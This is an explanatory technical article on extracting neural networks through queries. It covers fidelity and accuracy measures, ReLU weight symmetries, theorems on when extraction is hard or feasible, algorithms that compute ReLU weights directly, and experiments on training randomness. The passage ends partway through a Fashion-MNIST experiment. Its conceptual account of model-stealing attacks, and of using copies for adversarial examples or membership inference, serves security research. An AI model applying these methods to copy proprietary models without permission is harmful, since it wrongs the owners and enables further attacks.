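# How closely a neural network can be copied through queries: training randomness and the direct computation of ReLU weights

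## What it means to copy a neural network, and how closeness is measured

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without being able to look inside it. The usual setting is a prediction service, where a company trains a neural network, keeps it on its own servers and sells access to its answers. The network being copied is called the victim model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes two methods. Learning-based extraction trains a new network on the victim's answers. Analytic extraction, which many papers call cryptanalytic extraction, computes the victim's weights from its outputs without any training.

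In their conference talk, Jagielski and colleagues used a linear model to explain the difference between imitating a model and computing its weights directly. Suppose the victim computes f(x) = w·x, a weighted sum of 784 pixel values. An attacker can imitate it by collecting many inputs with their outputs and fitting a model to them. The attacker can also send the input (1, 0, …, 0), for which the output is exactly the first weight, and recover the other weights with 783 similar queries. This method does not work unchanged on neural networks because they are not linear, though a large family of them is piecewise linear. Imitation works on almost any network, but the copy and the victim usually still disagree on some inputs. Researchers have offered more than one explanation for these disagreements.

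### ReLU networks

A plain, fully connected neural network alternates two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. An activation function then acts on each of the resulting numbers separately. The activation that matters here is ReLU, the function max(0, x), which passes positive values and replaces negative ones by zero. One row of the matrix, together with its bias and its ReLU, is a neuron. A network with one hidden layer of h neurons and a single output computes

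f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₕ·max(0, wₕ·x + bₕ) + d

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j, bⱼ is its bias, aⱼ is its outgoing weight and d is the bias of the output. (The 2020 literature calls this a two-layer network, because it counts the output layer too.) A deeper network feeds the results of one ReLU layer into the next.

To see what such a function looks like, take one input and two neurons:

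f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − 3·max(0, x − 3) + 1

Up to x = 1, both neurons output zero, and the graph is a horizontal line at height 1. At x = 1 the first neuron becomes active and the line climbs with slope 2, reaching height 5 at x = 3. There the second neuron also becomes active, and the line falls with slope 2 − 3 = −1. The graph therefore has three straight pieces and two corners. Each corner occurs at a critical point, an input at which one neuron receives exactly zero. Each straight piece lies over a linear region, a set of inputs on which the same neurons are active.

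With two inputs the corners become creases, and the graph resembles a sheet of paper folded along straight lines, with flat facets between the folds. In deeper networks, creases from later layers bend where they cross those from earlier layers. The facets stay flat because a chain of linear maps is still linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) base their whole attack on this piecewise linearity in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*.

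A classifier has one raw output, or logit, per class. A softmax usually converts the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1, by replacing each logit zᵢ with exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability.

### Training, randomness and distillation

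Training starts from some initial weights and lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's answers fit the labels in the training data. For classifiers the common choice is cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch B of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on each, and moves the weights a little way downhill:

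θ_new = θ_old − (η / |B|) · Σ ∇H(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), summed over the examples i in B

Here θ stands for all weights and biases, H for the cross-entropy and η for the step size. Batches typically hold from ten to a few hundred examples, according to *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018). *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that large datasets contain so many similar examples that using all of the data for every step would be wasteful. But with batches, the path of the weights depends on which examples happen to be drawn at each step.

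Training also has to start from random weights. If all weights begin at zero, every neuron in a layer performs the same computation, and gradient descent cannot make them differ. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes this as a failure to break the permutation symmetry between neurons. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a network of four hidden neurons, trained to separate a disk of points from the ring around it. The network reached 100.0% accuracy when it started from random weights, but stayed at 50.0% after 3,000 passes through the data when it started from zeros.

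Software produces these random draws from a seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence, so reusing the seed gives the same initial weights or the same order of data. A training run can have several seeds. *The FID Lottery* (2026), for instance, trains an image-generating network with separate random generators for the initial weights, the data order and the noise in the loss. Fixing every seed still does not guarantee the same result. Computers round after every addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and parallel processors do not always add in the same order. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for a widely used training library, warns that results may differ between kinds of processor even with identical seeds.

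Distillation is the standard way to train one network to imitate another. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed it as a way to compress a large model, the teacher, into a small one, the student. The student trains on the teacher's probabilities instead of correct labels, because the probabilities of the wrong answers also carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but much more likely to be mistaken for that than for a carrot. To make these small probabilities larger, both networks divide their raw outputs by a temperature T before the softmax. At T = 4 the outputs 2, 1 and 0 give 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, a much softer distribution than the one above. The student then minimises −Σ pⱼ log qⱼ, where p is the teacher's softened distribution and q is the student's. Hinton and colleagues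 argued that the knowledge in a network is best thought of as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular weights. An attacker who distils a victim network makes the same assumption.

### Four goals, from exact weights to a useful model

Jagielski and colleagues arrange the possible aims of an attacker from strictest to loosest. At the strict end is a copy with the victim's exact architecture and weights, which they include only as a strawman, since no amount of querying can achieve it for a ReLU network. The two-neuron function above shows why. Multiply the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4:

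g(x) = 0.5·max(0, 4x − 4) − 3·max(0, x − 3) + 1

At x = 2 the old network gives 2·1 + 1 = 3 and the new one gives 0.5·4 + 1 = 3. At x = 5 the old one gives 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 and the new one gives 0.5·16 − 6 + 1 = 3. The two agree everywhere else too, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for every positive c. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) bases the general case on this property. Only the outgoing weight changes to compensate. Jagielski and colleagues write that one also divides the outgoing biases by c, but this is a slip, because it would turn the final 1 into 0.25 and shift every output.

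Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change the network's output either, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, state both symmetries for networks of any depth. The output stays the same if one permutes the neurons within each hidden layer, or multiplies any hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by some λ > 0 and divides its outgoing weights by λ. Many kinds of network have the permutation symmetry, but the scaling symmetry depends on ReLU or a similar activation (*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, 2021).

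The factor must be positive. With c = −1, the first neuron would compute max(0, 1 − x), which changes the function because the neuron is now active to the left of the corner instead of the right. Papers on analytic extraction therefore distinguish a neuron's signature, which is its incoming weights up to a common factor, from its sign, the one remaining bit, which determines the side of its boundary on which it is active. Some networks have further redundancies. The simplest is a dead neuron, which never switches on, but *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports others, and Grillo and Montúfar construct examples in which the weights can vary without changing the function, even though no smaller version of the network could compute it.

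Functional equivalence is the next goal down, and the strictest one that inputs and outputs allow. Writing O for the victim and Ô for the copy, it requires

Ô(x) = O(x) for every input x.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so an implemented attack needs a tolerance. Carlini and colleagues call two models f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S.

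The number ε is the largest error that counts as agreement, and δ is the share of inputs on which the error may be larger. In their experiments, S is the full range of allowed inputs, most of which look nothing like real data.

Fidelity asks for agreement only on inputs that come from a stated distribution D, and in practice only for agreement on the label:

fidelity = Pr[ argmax Ô(x) = argmax O(x) ], for x drawn from D.

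A functionally equivalent copy has a fidelity of 1 on every distribution, but the reverse does not hold. A fidelity figure means little without the distribution D it was measured on, which may consist of ordinary test images, images altered to cause mistakes, or random noise.

Task accuracy, the loosest goal, drops the victim from the formula altogether. It compares the copy with the true label y:

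accuracy = Pr[ argmax Ô(x) = y ], for (x, y) drawn from the task.

### Why accuracy and fidelity pull apart

Accuracy and fidelity are the same goal only if the victim makes no mistakes. If the victim is right on 90% of inputs, a copy with perfect accuracy has a fidelity of exactly 90%, because it disagrees with the victim wherever the victim is wrong. A copy with perfect fidelity repeats those mistakes, so its accuracy is also 90%.

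More generally, if the victim errs on a share e of inputs and the copy on a share e′, they disagree on at least |e − e′| and at most e + e′ of them (or on all of them, if that sum exceeds 1), as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains. These bounds help in reading older distillation results, which often report only accuracy. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and it made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened outputs. Its accuracy improved greatly, but the two networks could still disagree on anywhere from 7 to 141 images, because the smaller one may have repeated the large network's errors or made almost entirely different ones.

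High agreement can also arise without copying. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The paper's control is to train a second student by the same procedure on a different, independent teacher and measure how often it agrees with the first teacher. The first student's agreement with its own teacher is evidence of copying only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

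Formulas can also correct the agreement rate, but different formulas can give quite different impressions. Take two models for a ten-class task with equally frequent classes, each 90% accurate, that agree on 92% of inputs. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from chance (here 10%) and rescales, is 0.91. But since each model is wrong on 10% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 20%, and their 8% disagreement is 40% of that maximum. The impressions differ because kappa corrects for chance matches between labels but not for agreement that occurs because both models are right.

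In language models too, good performance doesn't necessarily mean close agreement with the teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found no statistically significant correlation between how well a distilled student performed on mathematical reasoning tasks and how often it agreed with its teacher.

### What the attacker sees, and what the copy is for

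Which goals an attacker can reach depends on how much of the victim's output they receive. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels. Here is what the attacker would receive at each level for an image whose raw outputs are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse.

| Level of access | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|
| Label only (the hard-label setting) | cat |
| Label and its score | cat 0.67 |
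| Top scores (here the top two) | cat 0.67, dog 0.24 |
| All scores | cat 0.67, dog 0.24, horse 0.09 |
| Raw outputs | 2, 1, 0 |

The last two rows differ little for an attacker if the scores are unrounded, because the logarithms of the scores equal the raw outputs up to a constant added to all of them. An attacker loses much more when the scores are rounded or withheld. Fuller outputs also help with imitation. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes the full distribution over possible next words as a richer training signal than the chosen words alone. Attackers also differ in how many queries they can make and in what they already know about the victim's architecture and training data.

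Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for copying a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working model without the cost of collecting data and training, and has no reason to reproduce the victim's mistakes, so accuracy is the right measure. Someone preparing a further attack needs fidelity or, better, functional equivalence. Such an attacker may search the copy for adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer, which work on the victim only if it gets the same inputs wrong. The attacker may also use the copy for membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data and relies on the victim's exact confidence. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that the holder of a copy can study it offline or fine-tune it for harmful purposes, without the original's access controls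 and usage limits.

### Two explanations for imperfect copies

Jagielski and colleagues attribute the shortfall of learning-based extraction to randomness. They argue that even an attacker with the victim's training data and settings would still need every random draw used in its training, down to the rounding on the processor. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) repeats this explanation when it cites their measured ceiling of about 93%.

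Stanton and colleagues looked instead for the cause in data and optimisation. The student's training inputs may be too few or of the wrong kind, so that it matches the teacher on all of them but still differs on new ones. Or the optimiser may fail to find a good match, so that the student disagrees with the teacher even on the training inputs. Experiments can distinguish these causes. If the data is the problem, more or better-chosen queries should improve the match. Measuring agreement on the training inputs shows directly whether the optimiser found a good match. If randomness is to blame, fixing the seeds should make the copies more alike.

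The accounts are compatible, though. Once trained, the victim is a fixed function, whatever randomness went into its training. A student with the victim's exact weights would have the lowest possible distillation loss, whatever seed it started from. Randomness can make a copy differ only if several functions fit the victim's answers equally well, or if the optimiser stops short of a perfect fit at a point that depends on where it began. An attacker who computes the weights directly does not need the seeds.

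## What theorems say about which networks can be copied from queries

Computing a network's weights directly can still take too many queries or too much computing time. Some theorems show that certain networks cannot feasibly be copied for this reason, and others guarantee that copying will succeed. These results rarely conflict because their assumptions are so different.

### Networks that need too many queries

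Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that nobody can copy exactly without a huge number of queries. The building block is a bump made from three ReLUs, all acting on one input feature x:

T(x) = max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − b) − 2·max(0, x − m), with m = (a + b)/2

All three terms are zero to the left of a. The function rises with slope 1 from a to its peak of (b − a)/2 at the midpoint m, then falls with slope −1 to zero at b. It stays at zero to the right of b because the three slopes add up to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

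The next step multiplies each bump by 2/(b − a), which makes its peak exactly 1, and combines k such bumps on k different features. With Bᵢ for the scaled bump on feature i, the network computes

f(x) = max(0, B₁(x₁) + … + Bₖ(xₖ) − (k − 1))

If even one bump is zero, the others add up to at most k − 1, and f is zero. So f is nonzero only inside a small box, where each of the k features lies in its own interval. (The paper multiplies by 1/(b − a), which is a slip. The bumps would then peak at 1/2, their sum could never exceed k/2, and f would be zero everywhere for k ≥ 2. The factor of 2 repairs the construction, and the theorem stands.)

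Suppose each feature can take p values (256 for an 8-bit pixel). Dividing the range of each of the k features into p intervals gives p^k non-overlapping boxes. An attacker who knows everything about the construction except which box the network uses can still only try inputs one at a time. Each answer of zero rules out only one box, so the attacker needs about p^k queries in the worst case. For k = 3, that is 256³, or about 16.8 million. For k = 8, it is 2^64, which would take about 585,000 years at a million queries per second, even though the network has only 25 hidden neurons.

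The theorem depends on the outer ReLU, which forms a second hidden layer with a single neuron, so it does not cover one-hidden-layer networks. Without the outer ReLU, the bumps would add up, and an attacker could find all three in at most 3 × 256 = 768 queries by varying one feature at a time. The count also relies on a bounded domain with finitely many values per feature. If the features could be any real numbers, the intervals could be arbitrarily narrow, and no fixed number of queries would be enough.

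This bound applies to functional equivalence and hardly limits fidelity. For k = 3, a copy that always returns zero disagrees with the victim on only one input in 16.8 million.

### Checking a finished copy

Even someone who has the weights of two networks may be unable to tell whether the networks are equivalent. Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing equivalence is NP-hard when the inputs consist of zeros and ones, so a fast method that worked in every case would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known.

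One of these is the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers v₁, …, v_d add up to a target s. An input x of zeros and ones selects a subset, and v·x is its sum. The proof compares a network that always returns zero with one whose output is nonzero only when v·x is between s − ½ and s + ½. For whole numbers, the two networks differ exactly when some subset adds up to s. For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 12, the second network's output is nonzero on the input (1, 0, 1), so the networks differ. With a target of 13, its output is zero on all eight inputs, so the networks are equivalent. The number of subsets grows quickly, reaching about 10^30 for 100 numbers.

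The difficulty again depends on the allowed inputs. If x could be any real vector, choosing one with v·x = s would immediately reveal the difference. The theorem means that there is no efficient general way to confirm that a copy is perfect, though an attack could still produce one. In practice, researchers therefore compare outputs on a sample of inputs.

### Learning from averages

A different argument applies to imitation. In the statistical-query model, a learning algorithm has no access to individual examples. It can query only averages, such as the share of inputs that have both a positive first feature and the label 1, and each answer may be off by a tolerance τ. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022), which uses this model, notes that about 1/τ² random examples are enough to simulate one such query. Gradient descent seems to fit this model, since it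 follows a gradient averaged over examples.

*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) proves a lower bound for networks with random weights. Their inputs and outputs are +1 or −1, and each neuron outputs only the sign of what it receives. The proof tracks the angle between two different inputs as they pass through the layers. If the cosine of that angle is c, one random layer changes it on average to (2/π)·arcsin c. A cosine of 0.9 falls to 0.71, 0.51, 0.34, 0.22 and 0.14 over five layers. Deep in the network, even similar inputs look unrelated, so the output has almost no correlation with any fixed function a learner might test it against.

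For a network of depth h, their bound is

p · max(r, q)² > e^{Ω(h)}

where p is the number of queries, 1/r is the smallest tolerance and 1/2 + 1/q is the accuracy reached. The symbol Ω(h) stands for at least some constant times h. (The paper prints O(h), which normally marks an upper limit, but the proof yields a lower one.) With only polynomially many queries of moderate tolerance, the advantage over guessing therefore shrinks exponentially with depth.

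The bound is weak for networks of ordinary depth. If the correlation shrinks by about 2/π per layer, as it does once it is small, the right-hand side is roughly (π/2)^h, or 37 for eight layers and 8,400 for twenty. In experiments, though, Das and colleagues saw training fail at much smaller depths than the bound requires. They trained student networks on 10 million examples from random networks with 512 inputs, 50 neurons per layer and depths from 2 to 20. Although the architecture was known, the students' score on new inputs fell from nearly perfect to the level of guessing as depth increased. The same happened when the random networks used ReLUs, and doubling the students' width did not help.

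The theorem remained a conjecture for ReLU in that paper. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to other activations that satisfy a stated condition. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), Chen, Gollakota and colleagues proved that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn some ReLU networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs, even when the outputs contain no noise. These networks are specially constructed rather than random.

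### Does gradient descent inherit the bound?

Jagielski and colleagues infer from Das and colleagues' theorem that most learning-based extraction also has exponential complexity, because stochastic gradient descent is a statistical-query algorithm. This inference has two weak points.

Hardness for statistical queries can disappear as soon as a learner sees individual examples. Consider a parity function, which returns 1 if an odd number of the inputs in some secret subset are 1. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so averages reveal almost nothing about the subset. For 100 inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, the lower bound that Chen, Gollakota and colleagues quote is about 10^26 queries, up to a constant factor. But each example gives a linear equation about the subset, and slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to solve for it by Gaussian elimination.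 An attacker who can choose the inputs needs only 100 queries, each setting one input to 1 and the rest to 0, because the answer shows whether that input belongs to the subset.

Stochastic gradient descent can, in principle, use information about individual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) compares gradient-based training with both statistical queries (SQ) and learning from random labelled examples (PAC). The comparison depends on how precise the gradients are relative to the batch size. A precise gradient from a single example gives much more information than a coarsely rounded average over a large batch, which gives little more than a statistical query. For a linear neuron, the single-example gradient is a multiple of the input, so the weights can record the example, and a network designed for the purpose could then run Gaussian elimination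 on the stored examples. Ordinary student networks are not designed this way and may well stay within the statistical-query limits, but that is a plausible assumption about how they train and does not follow from the theorem.

The other weak point is the choice of victim. Das and colleagues study networks with random weights, whereas a real victim is trained by gradient descent. We therefore know that training can produce the real victim, though a second run isn't guaranteed to reproduce it. Training may not be able to produce a random deep network at all.

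### Networks that hide a cryptographic key

The strongest negative results hold even when the attacker chooses every query and needs only an approximate copy. They rely on pseudorandom functions, which depend on a secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish such a function's outputs from random coin flips, even if it can choose the inputs. Anyone who could copy the function from queries could predict its outputs on new inputs, and so could distinguish them from coin flips.

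Fairly shallow circuits can compute such functions. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes one that five levels of majority gates can compute and that is secure if certain large numbers are hard to factor. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) pursues similar constructions based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ReLU neurons can imitate majority gates, so a neural network can compute these functions too.

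The circuits take bits as inputs, but an attacker can send a network any real numbers and might learn something from how the output changes between the bit values. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prevent this by adding a known penalty that forces the output to zero whenever an input is too close to the boundary between the two bit values. The answer to any real-valued query then follows from the answer to a query in bits. They conclude that no efficient attacker can copy all such networks with a mean squared error of 1/16 or less on Gaussian inputs. Six hidden layers are enough for this result under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography.

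Unlike the box network, these networks are hard to copy even on typical inputs. But their weights contain a key that someone deliberately put there, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce one.

### What an attacker can recover

In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved that the outputs of a network with sigmoid activations, which are smooth S-shaped functions, determine its weights up to trivial equivalences. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, cite this as the earliest work on model extraction. Fefferman's proof lets the inputs take complex values, for which a sigmoid becomes infinite at regularly spaced points. The network's architecture and weights can be recovered from the pattern of these points in its output. The outputs of a ReLU network do not always determine its weights in this sense, as examples by Grillo and Montúfar show, but according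 to their paper's title, most of these networks have identifiable parameters.

A uniqueness theorem assumes that the network's output is known for every input, so it gives neither an algorithm nor a number of queries. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives both for networks with one hidden layer. Its algorithm produces a copy with mean squared error at most ε on Gaussian inputs. The number of queries and the running time grow polynomially with the number of inputs, the number of neurons, the bounds on weights and biases, and 1/ε. The theorem makes no further assumption about the weights.

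The algorithm queries the network along a random straight line. Wherever the line crosses a neuron's boundary, the gradient jumps by a multiple of that neuron's incoming weights. Earlier methods locate these crossings by binary search, comparing the gradient at the ends of an interval with the gradient in the middle. This search usually misses the three-ReLU bump, because the gradient is zero at both ends and usually in the middle too. Finding a bump of width w takes about 1/w queries. Chen, Klivans and Meka instead divide the line into short equal intervals, treat the differences between gradients as candidate neurons, and fit a combination of them by linear regression. This can miss very narrow bumps, but they prove that crossings lie this close together only when the network contains clusters of similar neurons, and that a much smaller network can approximate each cluster.

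Without queries, the same bumps make learning harder. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that needs only random Gaussian examples, but the network must have positive outgoing weights and no biases. These sums are convex, so they cannot contain a bump, which needs a negative term. It is still unknown whether an efficient algorithm exists for outgoing weights of both signs, even without biases.

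*Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Liu, 2025) gives an algorithm that handles activations other than ReLU. It applies to sums of functions that each depend on the input along a single direction. The functions can have almost any shape, as long as they are not too steep and no two directions nearly coincide. Liu decomposes the sum into waves. Each function contributes waves only along its own direction, so the algorithm can search the space of waves and discard regions that contain almost none. It recovers, up to sign, every direction whose function is noticeably nonlinear, and approximates the whole sum for inputs within a chosen distance of the origin.

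### Exact recovery with two hidden layers

*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives an algorithm that recovers an exactly equivalent network if certain coincidences are absent. For example, no two linear regions along a coordinate axis may have the same affine function, and no two neurons may share a boundary. Binary search works under these conditions, and for d inputs and h neurons in one hidden layer, the algorithm needs on the order of h·log(1/δ) + h·d queries, where δ measures how far the network is from violating them. With 784 inputs and 100 neurons, the second term is 78,400, which is also the number of incoming weights.

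In this case, the algorithm doesn't need to search for the neurons' signs. Since max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), a neuron with the wrong sign differs from the right one only by a linear function. The algorithm can therefore guess every sign and correct all the errors at the end with a single linear term.

For two hidden layers, they also assume that the first layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, and that any change in a first-layer output affects the final output. The second assumption holds for most networks whose second layer has at least 3.5 times as many neurons as the first. The attack then has four steps.

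1. Find critical points along a coordinate axis and compute the boundary that passes through each.
2. Decide which boundaries belong to the first layer. Since second-layer boundaries bend at first-layer ones, the algorithm extends each boundary in a straight line past all the others and checks whether the output still has a crease there.
3. Find the signs of the first-layer neurons. Because the layer is narrow, the attacker can move the input in a direction that affects just one neuron. The output changes only on the side where that neuron is active.
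4. Use the recovered first layer to choose inputs that feed any desired nonnegative values into the second. What remains is a network with one hidden layer.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

The box network violates several of Daniely and Granot's conditions. The three neurons of each bump have parallel boundaries, the network is zero on most linear regions, and the outer ReLU keeps nearly every change in the first layer from reaching the output. Daniely and Granot call their conditions mild because coincidences such as parallel boundaries have probability zero for randomly chosen weights. That argument does not cover the requirement that changes reach the output. If the weights of the box network change slightly, it still returns zero almost everywhere on the allowed inputs, so nearby networks are hard to copy too.

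It is also much easier to copy a network accurately on average inputs than to match it on every input. Chen, Klivans and Meka can ignore a narrow bump of moderate height because Gaussian inputs rarely fall on it, but an attacker who wants exact equivalence has to find every bump. Liu notes that without more knowledge of a function's shape, finitely many queries can guarantee a close copy only on a bounded domain, even if the function has just one variable. Daniely and Granot have such knowledge because a ReLU network has finitely many straight pieces and their conditions limit how short these pieces can be.

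In return, they need a freedom to choose inputs and a precision that a real service may not offer. Their search reaches out to distances of 1/δ, whereas an image classifier may accept only pixel values between 0 and 1. They show that random changes to the weights, of size up to 2^−d, almost always remove the coincidences. For 784 inputs, that size is 2^−784, far smaller than the gap of about 2^−52 between 64-bit numbers near 1. The algorithm is efficient in theory because its complexity depends on the logarithm of δ, but it assumes exact answers, and they warn that rounding may spoil the reconstruction when δ is very small.

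Small errors in the answers do not always protect a model, since Liu's algorithm tolerates errors below a limit that shrinks polynomially with the size of the problem. Larger or random errors may be more effective, and Chen, Klivans and Meka suggest that suitable noise could make extraction provably hard. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite an existing result of this kind for attackers who cannot choose their inputs. Under a cryptographic assumption, small Gaussian noise in the outputs makes one-hidden-layer networks with biases and weights of both signs hard to learn. This result does not automatically apply to attackers who can choose inputs.

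### Networks trained on real data

A lower bound for a class of networks means that no efficient method works on every member, but the members people train may still be easy to copy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about cryptographic hardness results, which show what networks can encode when the data is unrestricted.

The positive theorems do not necessarily cover trained networks either. Daniely and Granot argue that training starts from random weights and is therefore unlikely to end in one of the coincidences the theorems exclude. This argument is reasonable but not a proof, and it does not cover networks that had some weights removed after training. Training can also produce neurons that are almost always active. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) reports such neurons in networks trained on images of digits and clothing.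 Finding Gaussian inputs that turn these neurons off could take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth.

The theorems also leave open whether networks with three to five hidden layers can be copied, because Daniely and Granot's guarantee stops at two and the Diffie–Hellman result starts at six. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues connect this question to an old open problem about the shallowest circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions. For a particular trained network of that depth, the practical way to find out whether it can be copied is to try an attack.

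None of these obstacles involves the victim's seeds. Whether training randomness limits imitation in practice is a question for experiments.

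## Experiments that train the same model twice

Researchers can directly measure the effect of training randomness by training the same model twice and counting the inputs on which the two networks disagree. They can also fix one source of randomness at a time to see how much each one matters. If the owner of the victim model cannot recreate it by repeating their own training procedure, an attacker who follows that procedure should not expect to either.

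### Initial weights, batch order and arithmetic

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested the sources of randomness separately on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. For each source, they trained 100 image classifiers that differed only in that source, then compared them in pairs on the test images. Networks with different initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of images. Networks that started from the same weights but received the data in a different order disagreed on 10.6%. When every source varied at once, the networks also disagreed on 10.7%.

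Even when every seed is the same, rounding can differ between runs if the processor adds numbers in a different order. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 rounds to 0.30000000000000004, and the error carries over into the result. In the second, 0.2 + 0.3 rounds to exactly 0.5.

Most training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which split long sums among thousands of threads. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the order of addition can change. Some operations add the threads' results in whatever order the threads finish. The software may also time several implementations of an operation, which add in different orders, and choose the fastest. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, such effects changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%, but networks trained with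 no other differences disagreed on 10.5% of images.

Changing the batch order also changes the rounding. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, using a TPU, a Google processor that always runs its operations in the same order. They put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into a single batch and varied only the order of the images within it. Mathematically, this makes no difference, because the gradient is an average over the same images. But the trained networks made different predictions, because adding the terms in a different order changed the rounding.

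### How training amplifies a last-digit difference

Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would make two runs diverge. They switched off all randomness and changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the 32-bit format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. Both networks ended at about 90% accuracy, but over many such runs the results varied roughly as much as with different seeds.

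A loss with a single weight θ shows how this can happen. Let the loss be θ⁴/4 − θ²/2, which has valleys at −1 and +1 and a ridge between them at 0. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent computes

θ_new = θ + 0.1·(θ − θ³)

Near the ridge, θ³ is negligible, so each step multiplies θ by about 1.1. A run that starts at 0.0000000001 reaches about 0.02 after 200 steps and is close to +1 by step 300. A run that starts at −0.0000000001 ends near −1. If the loss were a simple bowl, θ²/2, each step would multiply θ by 0.9, and the two runs would come together. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit hardly affected the training of linear classifiers, which have bowl-shaped losses.

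Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how far apart two runs end up by how much the loss rises along the straight line between their final weights. Changing one weight at the start of training caused a large rise, but the same small changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not remove the rise, so the two runs had probably learned different functions. Unlike near the ridge in the example, the distance between the weights did not grow exponentially, so real training runs must diverge in a more complicated way.

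Even if an attacker's network shared the victim's first training steps, later randomness could still make the two differ. Summers and Dinneen found that networks that were identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and then received different seeds varied nearly as much in accuracy as networks that differed from the start. Kwok and colleagues made only one change per run, whereas new seeds add differences at every step. Two networks can also disagree on individual images even when the loss does not rise between them.

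The length of training also affects how often two runs disagree. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training and compared the result with an unaltered run. After 128 passes through CIFAR-10, such pairs disagreed on 5.14% of test images, while pairs with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. In short training runs, the altered weight caused 7.0–7.5% disagreement and different seeds caused about 8.5%.

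### The Fashion-MNIST experiment

Jagielski and colleagues used repeated training to estimate how much randomness limits an attacker's ability to copy a model. They chose Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing in ten classes, because training on it is fast. They queried a victim model to label a dataset, then trained copies on it by supervised learning. The victim used seed 0 for both its initial weights and its batch order. For each of these, the copies used either seed 0 or one of two alternatives, and the researchers trained ten copies per setting. Three seeds for the weights, three for the batch order and ten repeats would give 90 networks, which is the number the paper reports.

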